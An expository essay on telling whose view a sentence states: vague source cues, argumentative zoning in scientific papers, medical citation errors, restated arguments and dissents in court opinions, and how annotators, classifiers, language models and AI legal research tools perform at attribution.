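Many cues name nobody in particular, such as "some argue", "it is said" and "reportedly". The Penn scheme labels these sources "arbitrary". One article says that index arbitrage, a trading strategy, "is said to add liquidity to markets", and then quotes a named man who thinks too much liquidity is a bad thing. Another says that East German "officials reportedly sought Honecker's ouster", meaning the removal of their leader. The holder of that claim is whoever reported what the officials were doing, not the officials themselves.

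A vague cue such as "some argue" may not refer to any real person. Turing reconstructs the argument that people can't be machines, but says he doesn't think anyone ever puts it "quite like this". The cue can also introduce a view that the author shares but would rather not defend openly. The label "arbitrary" covers both cases, and readers can't check which one applies because the holder is unnamed.

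Negation can change the view that a sentence attributes to someone, or leave the view without a holder. "Critics don't think the tax works" usually means that they think it doesn't work. "Critics didn't say that the tax works" leaves their view open. "No one believes that the tax works" attributes the view to nobody. The writer probably doesn't believe it either, but she could continue, "and yet it does". In the Penn scheme, this would fall under determinacy, which covers attributions that a negation cancels.

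Sometimes a careful reader can tell whose view a sentence states but not what the view is. Prasad and colleagues constructed the sentence "John doesn't think Mary will get cured because she took the medication." It can mean that John expects the medication to prevent a cure, or that he expects Mary to recover for some other reason, such as yoga.

Parenthetical cues are simpler in this respect, because speakers don't negate them. Maier and Bary note that "She would be late again, she didn't say" isn't acceptable English. Their explanation, for reports like "He's ill, Mary said", is that the cue gives the speaker's evidence for the claim, and Mary's *not* saying something would be no evidence for it. So in "The tax, they say, does not work", the "not" must be part of the critics' claim.

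### Cues that end a scope

The clearest sign that an attribution has ended is a judgment by the author that refers back to the whole view, such as Turing's "any part of this" or "With all this I agree". A closing quotation mark shows exactly where quoted words end, but the author may go on paraphrasing the same speaker. An attribution also usually ends when the author attributes a view to someone else. A new paragraph or a change of tense is weaker evidence, since a long account of one view can continue through either.

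Words of contrast don't always signal a return to the writer's own view, because the person whose view is being reported can use them too. In the *Wall Street Journal*, a director of a grain trader's firm says that the public is buying "when in reality there is plenty of grain". Here "in reality" is part of his claim, whereas in the German example it introduces the writer's correction. Maier and Bary discuss another German passage, in which a man named Rau advises another man to stay in office. The next sentence begins with "But" and says that the other man must make the decision himself. The subjunctive *müsse* shows that this is still Rau's view, but a reader of an English translation might well take it for the journalist's comment.

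Competent readers could disagree about whose view an entire paragraph states. In the ninth objection Turing considers, on extrasensory perception, he writes that the statistical evidence for telepathy "is overwhelming". He was probably speaking for himself, since he writes of the phenomena "How we should like to discredit them!" and calls the argument "quite a strong one" instead of rejecting it. But someone who has just read the theological objection might attribute the sentence about telepathy to an opponent, because it comes under the same kind of heading and has no cue to show whose view it is. Nor does any sentence in the paragraph rule out that Turing was joking.

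### How often annotators agree

When Prasad and colleagues tested agreement on 100 randomly chosen connectives (words such as "because" that link two statements), annotators agreed on 84% of them. The test was strict, because a difference in any feature, or in the words marked as the attribution, counted as disagreement on the whole item. But the sample was small, and a single annotator had done all the main work up to then, covering about 9,000 connectives.

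Spangher, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Informational Sources in News Articles*, had two annotators go through news articles sentence by sentence, including sentences with no cue. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On 50 articles that both annotators labelled, kappa was above 0.85 for whether a sentence had a source and 0.82 for which source it was. Slightly under half the sentences in the collection had a source, so chance agreement on the first question would be about 50%. A kappa of 0.85 therefore means the annotators agreed on about 92% of sentences.

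Those figures probably overstate how well two independent readers would agree, because one annotator, an experienced journalist, trained the other, an undergraduate, until their labels matched well. The two agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.45, on how the article's reporter had obtained the information, for example from an interview or a published report.

Spangher and colleagues also asked where the facts in a sentence came from, which is slightly different from asking whose view the sentence states. If a journalist takes a fact from a court record and states it as true, the record is the source, but the journalist also holds the view. The researchers left out sentences containing only the journalist's own analysis or speculation, but in an essay or opinion column it is often unclear whose view such sentences state.

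Their results do show that a sentence by itself may reveal little about whose view it states. They tried a simple rule that looked for a person or group in the same sentence as a verb of saying. It picked the right source for only 46% of the sentences that had a source, and for 53% when a program first worked out whom the pronouns referred to.

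## Rival hypotheses and disputed findings in scientific papers

Scientists usually credit earlier work by name and year, which often makes it easier to tell whose view a sentence states in a scientific paper than in a newspaper. But scientists also write down views they don't hold, and some of these have no citation because the scientists thought of them themselves.

Many such views appear in reviews of earlier work, where authors describe a rival method or finding before explaining what is wrong with it. Others are hypotheses that the authors go on to test. Baethge and Jergas (2025) wrote in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* that "it is hoped that error rates have improved", but when they measured how often medical papers misreport their sources, they found no improvement. Later they put a criticism they expected from readers as a question, "Have researchers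 been too rigid in determining authors' errors", and replied that checking is often straightforward and that independent raters mostly agreed. The question form hints that they may not accept the criticism, but "it is hoped" gives no such hint and doesn't say who holds the hope.

Authors also state rival explanations of their own results, and the evidence against these can be a long way from the explanation.

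### A rival explanation and the evidence against it

Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested how well language models can classify why one paper cites another, for example to give background or to extend its method. In some runs they withheld the sentence containing the citation and gave the models only abstracts or lists of authors. They warn in the introduction that such a prompt "can also surface whatever the model happens to remember" about the cited paper or its authors. A model could then get answers right by recognising a famous name.

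Quoted alone, those words sound like a finding, but they describe a possibility that Bezerra and Amancio went on to test:

1. They asked whether memory explains any accuracy that models reach without the citation sentence.
2. If it does, models should do better on heavily cited papers, which they have probably met more often in training.
3. They therefore compared the models' accuracy with the number of citations each cited paper had received.
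4. The rank correlation, which is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 or −1 when there is a perfect one, was never further from 0 than 0.04.

In the abstract, Bezerra and Amancio conclude that there is "no evidence of an author-fame memorization shortcut". In their highlights, they go further and write that the result rules the shortcut out. The weaker wording fits the evidence better. Given only author lists, the models scored a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all categories) between 0.09 and 0.35, so they had little success that memory could explain. A paper's citation count is also only a rough guide to what a model remembers about it.

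In the paragraph around the quote, the authors don't say whether the explanation is correct. They give their conclusion in the abstract and in a later section, so a checker who read only that paragraph would wrongly report that they had reached none. Looking for a citation wouldn't help, because the authors raised the explanation themselves.

### Argumentative zoning

Argumentative zoning labels each sentence of a paper by whose work it describes and the authors' attitude toward that work. Teufel and Moens developed it in *Summarizing Scientific Articles* (2002) to improve automatic summaries. A sentence that describes a solution may report the paper's main contribution or a method that the authors go on to criticise. If a program extracts only that sentence, readers can't tell which it is.

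Their scheme has seven categories. All but one of the examples below come from a 1993 paper by Pereira, Tishby and Lee on grouping words by the contexts in which they occur.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The paper's specific goal | "how to derive the classes directly from distributional data" |
| Textual | How the paper is organised | "section 2 describes our data" |
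| Own | Neutral description of the authors' new work | "The resulting clusters are intuitively informative" |
| Background | Generally accepted knowledge | Many word combinations are too rare to count reliably (paraphrased) |
| Contrast | Comparison with other work, or its weaknesses | "However, this is not very satisfactory" |
| Basis | Agreement with other work, or building on it | "based on a suggestion by Dagan et al." |
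| Other | Neutral description of other people's work | "In Hindle's proposal, words are similar if" they tend to occur in the same events |

The labels Own, Other and Background help identify who holds a view, while Contrast and Basis help show whether the paper endorses it. But a single label doesn't always settle either question. The sentence on Hindle's proposal is labelled Other, which is neutral. Pereira and his co-authors object in the next sentence that Hindle's idea often matches intuition "but it is not clear how it can be used directly" to build classes of words. That sentence is labelled Contrast, although its first half is a concession. A checker would need both labels to learn that the authors found Hindle's proposal inadequate for their purpose.

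A sentence labelled Own may also state something its authors don't believe. Annotators first ask whether a sentence refers to the authors' new work, and if it does, they can choose only Aim, Textual or Own. Bezerra and Amancio's sentence about what models remember concerns their own experiment, so it would probably be labelled Own, even though they found no support for the idea.

### How well annotators and a program applied the labels

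Teufel and Moens gave three annotators 17 pages of guidelines and 20 hours of training. Their kappa on 4,261 sentences was 0.71, equivalent to 87% agreement. In a second experiment, they only had to separate the authors' new work, other people's work and general background, and kappa rose to 0.78. In abstracts it was 0.98, so authors seem to be especially careful there to show which work is their own.

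The annotators found it harder to recognise criticism. When Teufel and Moens merged all the other categories into one, kappa for Contrast was only 0.59. They suggest that annotators' attention lapsed because critical sentences are scattered through long passages about the authors' own work.

Teufel and Moens then trained a program on 80 papers. It used 16 features of each sentence, such as its position, the section heading, any citation, and whether its subject was "we" or another researcher. The program was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent pieces of evidence. Its choice between Contrast and Own depends on this ratio:

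P(Contrast | features) / P(Own | features) = [P(Contrast) / P(Own)] × ∏ⱼ [P(Fⱼ | Contrast) / P(Fⱼ | Own)]

Here Fⱼ is the value of feature j, and the program ranks Contrast above Own if the result is above 1. The papers contained 8,240 Own sentences and 572 Contrast sentences, so the first bracket is about 1/14. The features together must therefore be more than 14 times as likely in a Contrast sentence as in an Own sentence for Contrast to rank higher, and a single "however" is unlikely to be enough.

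| | Program | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, all categories | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| F1 for Contrast | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Share of Contrast sentences found | 20% | 55% |
| Share of Other sentences labelled Own | 42% | 15% |

The last row matters most for quotes because it counts descriptions of other people's work that the program credited to the paper's authors. The program made this mistake with 828 of 1,974 sentences. The human figure comes from comparing two annotators, one of whom labelled 84 sentences as Own out of the 556 that the other had labelled Other.

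The program even labelled the sentence on Hindle's proposal as the paper's Aim, though the sentence opens with Hindle's name. The later words "if we have strong statistical evidence" may have caused the error, because "we" was on the program's list of words for the authors. A summary built from the program's Aim sentences would have presented Hindle's idea as what Pereira and his co-authors set out to do.

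Teufel and Moens noticed that readers often credit a sentence with no attribution to whoever the text last named, so they built a feature that did the same. Used alone, this feature reached a kappa of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for a version that looked for an attribution only within the sentence. Phrases such as "this system" were ambiguous, since 69% of them referred to the authors' own work and 28% to someone else's. When the researchers resolved these phrases by hand, the feature's kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.22.

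### Results with language models

Newer models do much better on similar tasks, though the categories differ. In *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review*, Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2025) tested how well 37 models sort sentences from scientific papers into seven categories, including one for results of earlier studies and one for their limitations. The best model without training on the task, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, scored an F1 of 82.6%. The best models trained on labelled examples scored above 96%.

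Those scores probably overstate how well the models would do on whole papers. The test had only 140 sentences, spread evenly over the categories, so one in seven described a limitation. In Teufel and Moens's papers, only 4.7% of sentences were Contrast. Suppose a model finds 90% of critical sentences and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If one sentence in seven is critical, 88% of its flags are right, but the figure falls to 69% if only 4.7% of sentences are critical.

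The categories also don't show whether the authors accept a finding, which a checker needs to know. A sentence about an earlier study's finding counts as a result even if the authors dispute the finding two sentences later.

*Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (Verma, Lüking and colleagues, 2026) separates authors' own claims from claims they report from earlier research. Three language models voting together found sentences containing claims with an F1 of 0.864, but this score doesn't measure how well they identified whose claim each one was. Human annotators classed 95% of the 199 claims as the authors' own, which leaves only about ten reported claims. The sample also included relatively few sentences from introductions and reviews of related work, where authors tend to discuss other people's claims.

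### How far a citation reaches

The stretch of text about a cited work, called the citation's reference scope, can run for several sentences. In Pereira and his co-authors' paper, the citation "Hindle (1990)" is in sentence 5 by Teufel and Moens's numbering. The description of "Hindle's proposal" is in sentence 8, and the objection is in sentence 9, where the only reference to Hindle is the word "His". A program that read only sentences 4 to 6 would find no criticism.

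Athar and Teufel (2012) showed in *Detection of Implicit Citations for Sentiment Detection* that programs limited to the sentence containing a citation miss much of the approval and criticism that authors express about the cited work.

When a citation comes at the end of a long sentence, it can be unclear whether it supports the whole sentence or only the last clause. Baethge and Jergas advise authors to put each reference directly beside the claim it supports.

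Vodička and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Citation Function Classification*, measured how context affects the classification of citation function, the purpose for which one paper cites another. They gave four small open models the full paragraph, a fixed number of words around the citation, or one to three surrounding sentences. Bezerra and Amancio report that macro-F1 ranged from 1.4% to 47.6% without task-specific training, depending on the model and the amount of context, and that the best model reached 73.3% after training. The setup matters a great deal, but the range mixes differences between models with differences in context, so it doesn't show how much the extra sentences helped.

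Bezerra and Amancio's experiment shows that context can't replace the citation sentence. All eight models did worse without the sentence on both collections of citations. Adding abstracts and author lists to it helped inconsistently, and on the larger collection significantly lowered scores when the prompt included three worked examples. Adding the *next* sentence is different, because an objection is more likely to appear there.

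On the same two collections, training still beats prompting. Koloveas and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, found this too:

| Macro-F1 | ACL-ARC (six purposes) | SciCite (three purposes) |
|---|---|---|
| Koloveas and colleagues, prompted | 0.637 | 0.783 |
| Koloveas and colleagues, trained | 0.685 | 0.868 |
| Bezerra and Amancio, prompted | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Bezerra and Amancio, trained | 0.70 | 0.85 |

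Both teams used open models much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so a stronger one might score higher. Bezerra and Amancio also tested on only 92 citations from ACL-ARC.

A higher score still wouldn't show that a model can recognise a rejected view. SciCite classifies citations as background, method or result, with no category for criticism. ACL-ARC puts comparison and contrast in one category. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) has a "contrasting" category, but it covers both findings that contradict the cited work and baselines that the citing paper improves on. A team can improve on an earlier method without thinking that its inventors said anything false.

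*Reading Between the Citations* (2026) uses a finer scheme for 8,260 claims from 127 computer vision papers. One set of labels records what the citing authors do with the earlier work, such as critiquing it, adopting it or using it as a benchmark. A separate label records whether their attitude is positive, negative or neutral. The labels therefore distinguish authors who use a paper as a benchmark from those who object to it.

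### Papers cited for claims they do not support

Researchers who study "quotation accuracy" in medicine check whether a cited source supports the claim that authors attach to it. Despite the name, the claim is usually a paraphrase, so a verbatim check would be no use here. Three reviews have combined their results:

- Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% with major errors.
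- Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, recalculated the rate from the original data and arrived at 14.5%.
- Baethge and Jergas, in their 2025 update, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong, including 8.0% with major errors.

The error rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% largely because errors were counted differently, so the fall doesn't show that authors became more careful. Many of the older studies calculated errors per reference, but authors cite each reference 1.56 times on average. A paper with 100 references and 25 errors therefore has 25 errors per 100 references but only about 16 per 100 quotations. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per quotation, the rate fell to 17.0%, almost the same as the new estimate. They found no trend since the 1980s.

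Error rates also vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas estimate that a new study could plausibly find a rate from 5% to 46%. The true average may be higher than 16.9%, because they had to estimate the number of quotations in 22 of the studies, and those studies had lower error rates than the rest (12.7% against 21.5%).

A major error usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. One example from an early study is a claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, which cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Baethge and Jergas also count secondary quotations, which cite a paper for something it only repeats from another source. These made up 5.3%.

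Baethge and Jergas don't separately count cases where authors cite a paper for a view it rejects. Most would presumably count as major errors, as do citations to sources that never mention the subject. But some could count as secondary quotations, if the paper was quoting or describing someone else's view. A rater who found a matching sentence in the source and read no further might mark the citation as correct. The 8.0% for major errors is therefore not a firm upper limit on how often authors cite papers for views they reject.

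In studies that trace how later authors cite a single paper, researchers could count these cases more easily, because they need to establish only that paper's conclusions before checking every citation against them. Baethge and Jergas excluded such studies from their review to avoid selection bias, since researchers may choose a paper because others often misquote it. Their review therefore can't show whether anyone has counted these cases separately.

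## Parties' arguments restated in court opinions

Judges also write down views they reject, because most cases have a losing side and the court has to explain why that side's arguments failed. Judges usually name the party whose argument they are restating, so it should be easier to recognise than a rival hypothesis that scientists raise without a citation. But lawyers and later courts search opinions for statements of law, and a restated argument can look like one. They do this often, including in countries where earlier decisions are not binding. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, studied 272 decisions by the two Czech supreme courts and found that over a third of the courts' arguments relied on earlier cases.

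A court restates an argument partly to show the losing side that the judges understood and considered it. The restatement also tells readers what the court is deciding. An appeal court mostly rules on the errors that the appealing side alleges, so its ruling is hard to understand without knowing what those were. If the case goes to a higher court, the judges there can compare each argument with the reply it received.

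### Where courts put recitals

The European Court of Human Rights usually separates the parties' arguments from its own reasoning. In its longer judgments, it puts the arguments on each complaint under a heading such as "The parties' submissions", often with one subheading for the applicant and another for the government. Its own reasoning follows under "The Court's assessment".

The headings in a judgment can show whose view a sentence states, but a short quote leaves them out. A sentence under the government's subheading might read, "The ban had been necessary to prevent disorder." Quoted alone, it sounds like a finding by the court, and "had been" is the only hint that it isn't. Even a sentence under "The Court's assessment" may not state the court's view, because the court may repeat an argument there before answering it.

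American opinions are more often organized by issue, with the parties' arguments and the court's ruling under the same heading. The California Court of Appeal's *Jones v. Goodman* (2020), a dispute about legal fees, has headings for the statute, the legal principles, the fee request and the timing of the motion, but none for the parties' arguments. In the part on fees, a sentence beginning "Defendants contend" gives the defendants' argument, and the court starts its reply in the next sentence, which begins "But as previously noted".

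American courts answer an argument soon after stating it, so a few extra lines of context may be enough to correct a misleading quote. In a Strasbourg judgment, the answer can be pages away, but the nearest heading above the quote usually shows whose argument it is.

### *Jones v. Goodman*

Trevor Jones claimed that two college friends, Paul Goodman and Griffin Thall, had agreed to give him 5% of their bracelet business, Pura Vida. He lost at trial in 2018. Goodman and Thall then asked the court to make him pay their costs, under a law that allows this if someone has acted "arbitrarily, vexatiously, or not in good faith".

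They filed a motion for $315,279.40 in lawyers' fees on 21 December 2018, the last day to ask. On 11 January 2019, they filed an amended motion that added $34,060.20 for an expert witness. The trial court refused the amended motion because it was three weeks late. The court said it would have refused it anyway, because it did not find that Jones had acted in any of the ways the law describes.

Goodman and Thall appealed against both reasons and lost. The California Court of Appeal deals with the lateness of the motion in this order:

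1. It sets out the deadline and the dates.
2. It concludes that the amended motion "was untimely".
3. It restates the defendants' arguments in three sentences.
4. It says, "Defendants' arguments are not well taken."
5. It gives reasons, and adds that a mistake about lateness would not have changed the result.

The first sentence of the recital opens with "Defendants contend" and has three parts, separated by semicolons. The second part reads in full "substantial compliance with the rule is all that is required", meaning that coming close to meeting the deadline is good enough. The three parts form a single list of the defendants' arguments, so "Defendants contend" applies to all of them, though in other sentences semicolons can make it unclear how far an attribution reaches.

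Quoting only the second part leaves out both signs that the court rejects it. "Defendants contend" comes 26 words before the quote starts, and the sentence rejecting the arguments begins 93 words after the quote ends. A quote that included both would be nearly 140 words long.

The court doesn't reject everything in the recital:

| What the defendants argued | The Court of Appeal's response |
|---|---|
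| They filed their first motion on time | Accepts it |
| The deadline is not "jurisdictional", meaning that a court can still consider a late motion | Accepts it |
| The trial court therefore had no authority to refuse the amended motion as late | Rejects it |
| Substantial compliance is enough | Rejects it, with no separate reason |
| The amended motion should "relate back", so that it counts as filed on the date of the first one | Rejects it, because they cited no authority for applying this doctrine to motions |
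| Jones gave up his right to object by not raising the issue | Rejects it, with no separate reason |
| The trial court should have ignored the expert's fees and considered the rest | Rejects it, and points out that the trial court did consider the motion on its merits |

A program that treated every recital as a list of rejected views would be wrong about the first two rows. Searching for a specific reply to each argument would miss the rejection of the substantial compliance argument, because the court rejects it only in the general statement that the arguments are "not well taken".

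The court's reply on relating back is also easy to miss because it's in a footnote to the recital's first sentence. There the court explains that the doctrine applies to pleadings, such as the complaint that starts a lawsuit, and that a motion isn't a pleading.

A reader could also overstate the ruling in the other direction. The court says that the defendants "provide no authority" for extending the doctrine, which is weaker than saying that no amended motion can ever relate back. It also says that the outcome would be the same even if the trial court had been wrong about lateness, so lawyers could argue over whether the point about lateness is a holding. But nobody could fairly cite the case as accepting the defendants' argument.

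### The order in Greenspan's suit against Musk

In November 2025 a San Francisco trial court did cite the case that way. Aaron Greenspan, who runs the legal document website PlainSite, had sued Elon Musk and others for defamation and securities fraud. The defendants filed a motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly throw out lawsuits that target protected speech. Greenspan objected that the motion was late. The Star's *Man who lost key motion in Elon Musk suit alleges judge used* (2025) reports that on 13 November Judge Joseph Quinn threw out most of Greenspan's claims and made him responsible for the defendants' legal fees.

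On whether the motion was late, Quinn wrote that the law let him consider such a motion at any time. A handwritten addition to the order cited *Jones v. Goodman* as further support. According to Above the Law's *Court's Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination*, the addition cited the case for a rule that an amended motion relates back "as long as the initial motion was in 'substantial compliance' with the governing rule".

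The order attributes to the Court of Appeal an argument that the court rejected, and it also changes the argument. Goodman and Thall listed substantial compliance and relating back as separate points. They had filed their first motion on time, so they had no reason to argue that it only came close to meeting the deadline. The order combines the two points into a rule that nobody proposes in the opinion.

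A verbatim check might not have caught this. Above the Law treats the whole phrase beginning "as long as" as a quote and points out that it isn't in the opinion. Greenspan's brief treats only "substantial compliance" as quoted, and those two words are in the opinion, so on his reading the quote passes the check. The case is also real, so a program that looks only for invented cases wouldn't flag it.

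Days after Above the Law published its article, Quinn amended the order. He crossed out the passage and made other edits but did not change the result. In December, Greenspan asked him to reconsider, alleging that the court had used AI and listing further errors, including invalid citations and fabricated quotations. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Musk Defendants* (2026), reports that Musk's side called this a "hallucination conspiracy" and attributed the mistakes to scrivener's errors, meaning slips in writing or copying.

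Quinn denied the request in January 2026. According to *Judge Dispels Man's Claim That AI Generated Musk-Tesla Opinion* (Mealey's, 2026), he attributed the mistakes to scrivener's errors and the court's misreading of precedent, and said AI was not the cause.

The other evidence on whether AI was involved is weak. Joe Patrice, the lawyer who wrote the Above the Law article, told a reporter that the mistake had the hallmarks of AI, because a person would see that the passage was there to set up a rejection. But people misreport sources too, and in medical papers they have done so at a fairly steady rate since the 1980s, long before language models. According to The Star, the San Francisco court's policy requires judges to disclose AI help only when it produces a "substantial portion" of their work, so a lack of disclosure would be weak evidence that they didn't use it. Quinn's explanation is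 first-hand, but he was defending his own order. If he is right, an experienced professional reader mistook a recital for a ruling without using AI.

The mistake probably didn't decide the motion, since Quinn reached the same result after removing it. Greenspan disagreed, arguing that the errors together had "handed the case" to Musk. Above the Law also warned that a later court might copy the mistaken rule. That risk is limited because a trial court's order doesn't bind other California courts, but lawyers and search tools could still pick up the rule from the order.

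Many of the AI errors that courts have caught would be easier for a program to find than a party's argument quoted as the court's own view. The Star describes an appeal in which 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and a verbatim check would have flagged them. It also reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 600 confirmed AI errors in legal filings by December 2025. The law professor Eugene Volokh points out that the database omits errors that courts didn't mention. Courts are less likely to notice a real but misattributed sentence than an invented case, so misattributions may be especially rare in the database.

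### AI tools for legal research

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found that AI legal research tools made the same kind of mistake. They tested three commercial tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. In principle, the model can then answer from real cases instead of from memory.

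The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Of these, 80 were general questions about law, 70 were about particular places or times, 22 rested on a false assumption, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers ran the tests between March and May 2024.

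They then scored every answer by hand:

- An answer was accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it.
- It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer, or gave a correct answer without citing support for its main claims.
- It was a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it cited a source that didn't support the claim.

This definition of hallucination is broader than the everyday one, which often covers only invented cases. The citation in Quinn's order would count as a hallucination if a tool had produced it, even though *Jones v. Goodman* is a real case. To test the scoring, another person independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores on 85.4% (a kappa of 0.77).

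| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | More than 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | More than 1 in 6 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for errors. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so the figures don't show how often lawyers would encounter hallucinations in ordinary use.

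Magesh and colleagues give two examples in which Westlaw's tool confused a party with the court. In the first, the tool's answer stated that a court had recognised users' "full intellectual property protection" for their creations in the online game Second Life. The court had only reported that Linden, the game's maker and the defendant, "announced that it would recognize" that protection. The passage that the tool cited makes clear that the words describe Linden's announcement, so a quote cut from its context doesn't explain the error.

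In the second example, the tool's answer was that a federal appeals court had found a section of US law unconstitutional. The defendant had argued this, and the court rejected the argument. But the opinion also discusses a Supreme Court decision that held one application of one subsection unconstitutional, and elsewhere in their paper the researchers suggest that the tool exaggerated that decision and attributed it to the wrong court. The error may therefore not be a case of mistaking a party's argument for a ruling.

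In some of the other errors, the view belonged to a lower court. Westlaw's tool attributed a trial court's view to the Alaska Supreme Court, which had reversed it. An appeal court has to describe the decision it is reviewing, so its opinion can contain a complete and confident ruling that it then overturns. A checker who looked only for phrases such as "Defendants contend" would miss these errors.

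The study doesn't give a rate for crediting a court with a party's argument. The researchers put the Second Life example under "reasoning errors", which contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, or about a fifth of all its answers. That category covers every kind of faulty reasoning, so those figures are little help in estimating how common this particular error is. The ten Westlaw errors that the paper describes can't be used to work out the rate either, because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

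The figures are also too old to describe the tools that lawyers use now. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary on the study, notes that Lexis released a new product, Protégé, in January 2025 and Westlaw followed with a version of CoCounsel in August. Both companies disputed the original findings. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its internal tests had found fewer hallucinations, but an article that LLRX quotes says the companies have not published their data.

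Some evidence suggests that the newer tools haven't removed the problem. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeal court criticised a lawyer over briefs prepared with CoCounsel. The cases he cited were real, but the court found false quotations and misleading arguments. It held the lawyer responsible, as he had left his staff to check the tool's work. We can't tell from one lawyer's briefs how often this happens, or whether CoCounsel does better than the tool tested in 2024.

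### Programs that label who is arguing

A program could prevent some of these mistakes by labelling each argument in a judgment with the person or body making it. Ivan Habernal, one of Koref's co-authors, led a 2023 study that did this for Strasbourg judgments, labelling arguments by type as well as by who was making them, such as the applicant, the state or the court. Strasbourg judgments are relatively easy to start with, since a program can learn much of the answer from the headings. A good score on them wouldn't show that the same program would work on an American opinion.

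Without such headings, a program reading *Jones v. Goodman* would have to learn to look at the verb as well as the subject to tell the defendants' arguments from the court's own views. All three sentences of the recital have the defendants as their subject, with the verb "contend" or "claim". But the footnotes also contain "Defendants provide no authority" and "Defendants have failed to show", which are the court's own criticisms.

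Anyone checking whose view a quote states would also have to notice when the court agrees with someone it is describing. The California Court of Appeal writes that the trial court considered a motion after "recognizing the late filing was not a jurisdictional bar". The trial court made this point, but the word "recognizing", like "proved", shows that the Court of Appeal accepts it too.

In the Czech study by Koref and colleagues, annotators marked only the reasoning that a court adopted and left out arguments that it explicitly rejected. They did not record who had made an argument. They found adopted arguments in 1,237 of 9,183 paragraphs, or 13%. The rest contained other material, such as facts and procedure, along with any arguments the court had rejected.

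The best program separated paragraphs with adopted arguments from the rest with a score of 82.6%. This score is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of paragraph:

balanced F1 = (F1 for paragraphs with arguments + F1 for paragraphs without) / 2

It is easy to get a high second score, because most paragraphs contain no adopted argument. A program that always answered "no argument" would score about 0.93 on those paragraphs and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.46. The best program did much better, but if its F1 was, say, 0.95 for paragraphs without adopted arguments, it was only about 0.70 for paragraphs with them.

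A perfect score on this task would show that a program could tell the reasoning a court adopted from everything else, but not that it could tell whose arguments the other passages state. The actual score doesn't show how often the program mistook a recital for the court's reasoning, because a mistake about a recital counts the same as a mistake about a paragraph of facts.

The annotators also labelled whole paragraphs, which is too coarse for checking a short quote, because one paragraph can contain both a rejected argument and the reasons for rejecting it. In *Jones v. Goodman*, a program would have to work on parts of sentences, because the court accepts that the deadline "is not jurisdictional" but rejects the words right after the semicolon.

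## Dissents printed alongside the court's opinion

Judges who lose the vote often publish their own opinions, called dissents, in the same document as the court's opinion. A program could therefore find every recital in a decision and still attribute to the court views it rejected. Unlike a recital, a dissent states what its author believes, so a reader can be mistaken only about whether that judge speaks for the court.

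The wording of a dissent can make this mistake easy. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the US Supreme Court struck down the part of the Defense of Marriage Act that defined marriage in federal law as the union of a man and a woman. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote near the start of his dissent, "We have no power to decide this case." By "we" he meant the Supreme Court, so the sentence sounds like a ruling, but the majority had concluded that the Court did have the power. Only the heading shows that the sentence comes from a dissent.

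### Which judges support which part

Besides dissents, several other kinds of opinion may not state the court's view. A judge who agrees with the outcome can write a concurrence, either to add a point or to reject the majority's reasons. If most of the judges agree on the outcome but no set of reasons has majority support, the opinion with the most support among those judges is only a plurality opinion. A judge can also dissent in part, or join only some parts of a colleague's opinion.

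It therefore helps to count the judges separately for each part of an opinion. A part speaks for the court if

(its author + the judges who join that part) > half the judges taking part in the case

With nine justices, that means at least five:

| Opinion | Part | Justices behind it | Does it speak for the Court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalia's dissent in *Windsor* | Part I, on the power to decide the case | 3 | No |
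| Scalia's dissent in *Windsor* | The rest | 2 | No |
| Joint opinion in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), on abortion | Part II, on the liberty that the Constitution protects | 5 | Yes |
| Joint opinion in *Casey* | Part IV, on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws | 3 | No |
| Leading opinion in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), on sex discrimination | All | 4 | No |

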